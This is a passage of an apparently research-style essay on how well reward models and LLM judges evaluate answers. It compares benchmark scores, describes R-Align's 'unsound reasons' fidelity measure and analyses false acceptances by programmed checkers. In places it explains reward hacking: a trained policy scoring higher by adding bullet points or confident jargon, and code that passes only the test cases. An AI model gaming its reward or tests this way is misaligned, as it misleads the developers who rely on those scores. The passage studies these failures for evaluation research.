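None of these three studies compares solving and judging on the same problems, so they can't directly measure the gap between the two. They suggest that the gap has narrowed where each step has a visible result and is still wide where a judge has to check a long record against rules or evidence.

### Small reward models against large judges

A small reward model can judge better than a large general-purpose model in some domains, so general capability alone does not determine how well a model judges. The top model in the 2025 RewardBench 2 results was a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable language models.

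| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Only the mathematics row matches what we would predict from capability tests. Some of Gemini's deficit in the other rows may not be due to bad judgement. The safety labels follow the benchmark's own rules about when to refuse, and there is no reason to expect a general-purpose judge to follow the same rules. In the focus domain, the wrong answers respond to a slightly different prompt, and excluding that domain shrinks the small model's lead from 4.6 points to 2.0.

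In Malik and colleagues' experiments, training data affected scores in the focus domain far more than model size did. A reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 71.3 on focus after training on the Tulu preference data and 93.7 after training on Skywork's. Keeping the Tulu data but moving to a 70-billion-parameter base lowered the score to 63.2, although the researchers tried fewer settings at that size. A capability test of the base model can't measure the effect of data the model hasn't yet been trained on.

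The factuality results show how much a judge's performance can vary with the task format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the two models whose agreement decided the factuality labels, but it scored 73.3 when Malik and colleagues later tested it as a judge on the same domain.

Small reward models don't always judge better than general models. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B beat Claude 3.5 by 20 points on PPE's coding pairs, but on JudgeBench's coding pairs, four of the five reward models tested scored exactly 50 percent, the same as guessing. JudgeBench's overall scores also favor reward models. A scalar reward model gives an answer the same score whichever order the pair is shown in, so it gets 50 percent by guessing, while a judge that guesses gets 25 percent. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.3 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 56.9 as a judge, but the scoring rule could account for the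 entire difference.

Predicting what people like depends even less on the ability to solve problems. Sun and colleagues list scores for two 7-billion-parameter generative reward models trained with the same method, RM-R1. The first started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, and the second from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The second scored higher on PPE's correctness problems (64.7 percent against 62.0) but much lower on PPE's human votes (53.5 percent against 65.2), where it did worse than the rule that picks the longer answer.

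Larger models show the same pattern. According to *R-Align*, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 69.8 percent of PPE's human votes, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, matched only 62.7 percent. GPT-5 matched 66.6 percent without extended reasoning and 64.7 percent with it, and the far smaller Qwen3-14B matched 65.2 percent. The more capable judges may be right to disagree with some voters, but a developer who wants to model human preferences can't assume that the newest language model will match them best.

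### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* describes two generative reward models that were almost equally good at picking the better answer but had opposite effects in training. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO under identical settings. For each prompt, the policy received +1 if the reward model preferred the policy's answer to a fixed answer from another model, and −1 if not. Answers much longer than the fixed one also received −1.

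Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general chat. In the table, "unsound" is the percentage of correct verdicts that came with the wrong reasons.

| Test | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | RRM-32B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: unsound | RRM-32B: unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
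| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE human votes | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

The researchers propose that the unsound reasons caused the collapse. Their example is a user who froze during a presentation. One reply offers sympathy and practical steps in a bulleted list, and the other explains the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A judge that prefers the kind reply because it has bullet points gets the item right. In training, though, the policy can raise its score from that judge by adding bullet points to an unkind reply.

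To check the reasons, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every pair. For HelpSteer3 it combined the comments of several human reviewers. The other two datasets have only labels, so it worked out why the labelled answer might be better. Gemini then picked out the decisive points in the reference, such as a calculation error, and checked whether the reward model's explanation named them. A vague remark that one answer is "more detailed" doesn't count. The fidelity score is the share of all items with both a correct verdict and matching reasons:

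fidelity = accuracy × (1 − unsound share)

On HelpSteer3 this gives 44.5 percent for Qwen3-14B and 30.6 percent for RRM-32B, a clear difference where accuracy showed none.

Across seven reward models, the correlation with the average performance of the trained policies was 0.92 to 0.96 for the fidelity score and 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy, depending on the test set. Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B, the one reward model that failed badly. Calculated from the published scores of the other six, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Checking reasons still helps, but ordinary accuracy is much more informative among these six models than the results for all seven suggest.

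Training gives further evidence that a model can reach correct verdicts for unsound reasons. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B further and rewarded only correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. When they also rewarded matching reasons, accuracy reached 76.3 percent and the unsound share fell to 29.2 percent. A policy trained with this second model averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for a policy trained with the model rewarded only for verdicts.

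A language model can decide for one reason and write down another, so an explanation that names the right point doesn't prove that the point produced the verdict. The researchers also acknowledge that a judge may have a good reason that the reference leaves out. For the PPE votes, nobody knows why the visitor preferred an answer, so Gemini's explanation is a guess. The check also doesn't work for a scalar reward model, which gives no reasons.

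More capable models generally had fewer unsound verdicts, which is a point in favour of capability tests. On HelpSteer3, extended reasoning lowered the share of unsound verdicts from 20.5 to 11.7 percent for GPT-5. But reasoning raised it from 24.9 to 29.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, and RRM-32B, which was trained specifically to judge, did worse than a general-purpose Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Such training can evidently make a model's verdicts less sound than its size and reasoning would suggest.

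### When one judge checks another

Developers often use an LLM judge to grade the trained policy, which can hide faults that the judge shares with the reward model. Suppose training makes a policy's answers 0.2 points worse but fills them with confident jargon, and both the reward model and the judge score the answers 0.5 points too high because of it. The judge's scores then rise by 0.3 points even though the answers got worse. Testing on more prompts would make the 0.3 estimate more precise but would not remove the 0.5-point bias.

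Language model judges share faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong judges agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time but favoured long answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers.

*R-Align* could favour Gemini 3 Pro in two ways, because Gemini wrote the reference explanations and decided which explanations matched them, and it also took the test. Its unsound shares were by far the lowest of any model, between 1.6 and 5.6 percent, as one would expect of a model compared with its own writing. The paper reports an F1 of 0.90 for Gemini's decisions against human ones on 53 items. Accepting every explanation would have scored about 0.75 if 60 percent of them matched, so Gemini was clearly doing more than that. But all 53 explanations came from Qwen3-14B, so the check couldn't show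 whether Gemini favours its own.

A shared bias could also affect the evaluation of the policies. Compared with the untrained Qwen3-8B, the best policy gained 12.8 to 33.7 points on WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge, three chat benchmarks graded by LLM judges. It lost 0.4 to 1.4 points on all five benchmarks with a programmed check, which cover mathematics, science, code and instruction following. This difference doesn't prove a shared bias, because the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, so a real improvement should appear in chat, and the untrained model was already strong at mathematics and code. Without human readers, however, the results don't show whether the answers improved or just suited the judges' taste.

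Grading with a model from another developer helps only if that model has different faults. In experiments by Shang and colleagues, the results depended heavily on which reward model supplied the ground truth. Human ratings of a few hundred answers would be a more independent check. There only need to be enough ratings to show whether the LLM grader correctly identifies the direction of the change.

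### Rubrics, reasoning judges and checkable rewards

One could object that this problem is disappearing. Developers increasingly train on verifiable rewards, or give a reasoning judge a rubric, a list of written criteria for a good answer. If explicit checks and capable judges supply the rewards, there may soon be no separate reward model to evaluate.

For mathematics and code, a programmed check is better evidence than any learned score. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) call such tasks the most direct route to large-scale feedback. They also point out that creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated agent tasks can have several good outcomes. Scores from rubrics and judges are still proxies for those tasks, and the survey treats the accuracy of feedback as something to evaluate separately from the policy's capability.

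A rubric states the criteria, but a model still has to apply them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares several language models that scored answers against the same written criteria. More capable judges did better regardless of model family, as the capability argument predicts, but only slightly. On mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.705 and one with 70 billion scored 0.711, where 0.5 is chance. The judges also disagreed considerably on individual criteria, even when their total scores were about equally accurate. A developer who uses a single criterion as a reward therefore can't rely on the accuracy of the total.

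Giving a judge written rules may not improve its judgment either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* gave judges the policy document that the customer service agent was supposed to follow. This made no difference to the weaker judge. The stronger judge became stricter overall but no better at telling good conduct from bad.

As for reasoning judges, RRM-32B is one. It writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and the policy trained with it collapsed.

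Programmed checks also make errors. When Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, they found that automatic checkers had marked some correct solutions wrong because of small differences in format. They had GPT-4o-mini grade the same answers and dropped those for which the two grades differed. Checkers can also accept bad answers, such as the lucky guesses that PPE's filter was meant to limit, or code that handles only the test cases.

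How much a false acceptance matters depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose a checker gives 1 to every answer that it accepts and 0 to the rest. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z(x), so training doesn't change the proportions among them. If the starting policy gives correct answers with probability g and wrong but accepted ones with probability f, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

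f / (f + g)

both before and after training. This is a real advantage over a reward model that gives its highest scores to bad answers, because there the bad ones crowd out the good. On a problem that the policy solves 20 percent of the time, with false acceptances at 1 percent, about 5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. On a problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts, the same checker produces accepted answers that are 91 percent wrong.

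A checker can look reliable on ordinary problems even if most of the answers it accepts on the hardest ones, where developers most want the policy to improve, are wrong. Neither high policy capability nor a rising reward reveals this. Developers can detect it by reading a sample of accepted answers to problems the policy rarely solves.
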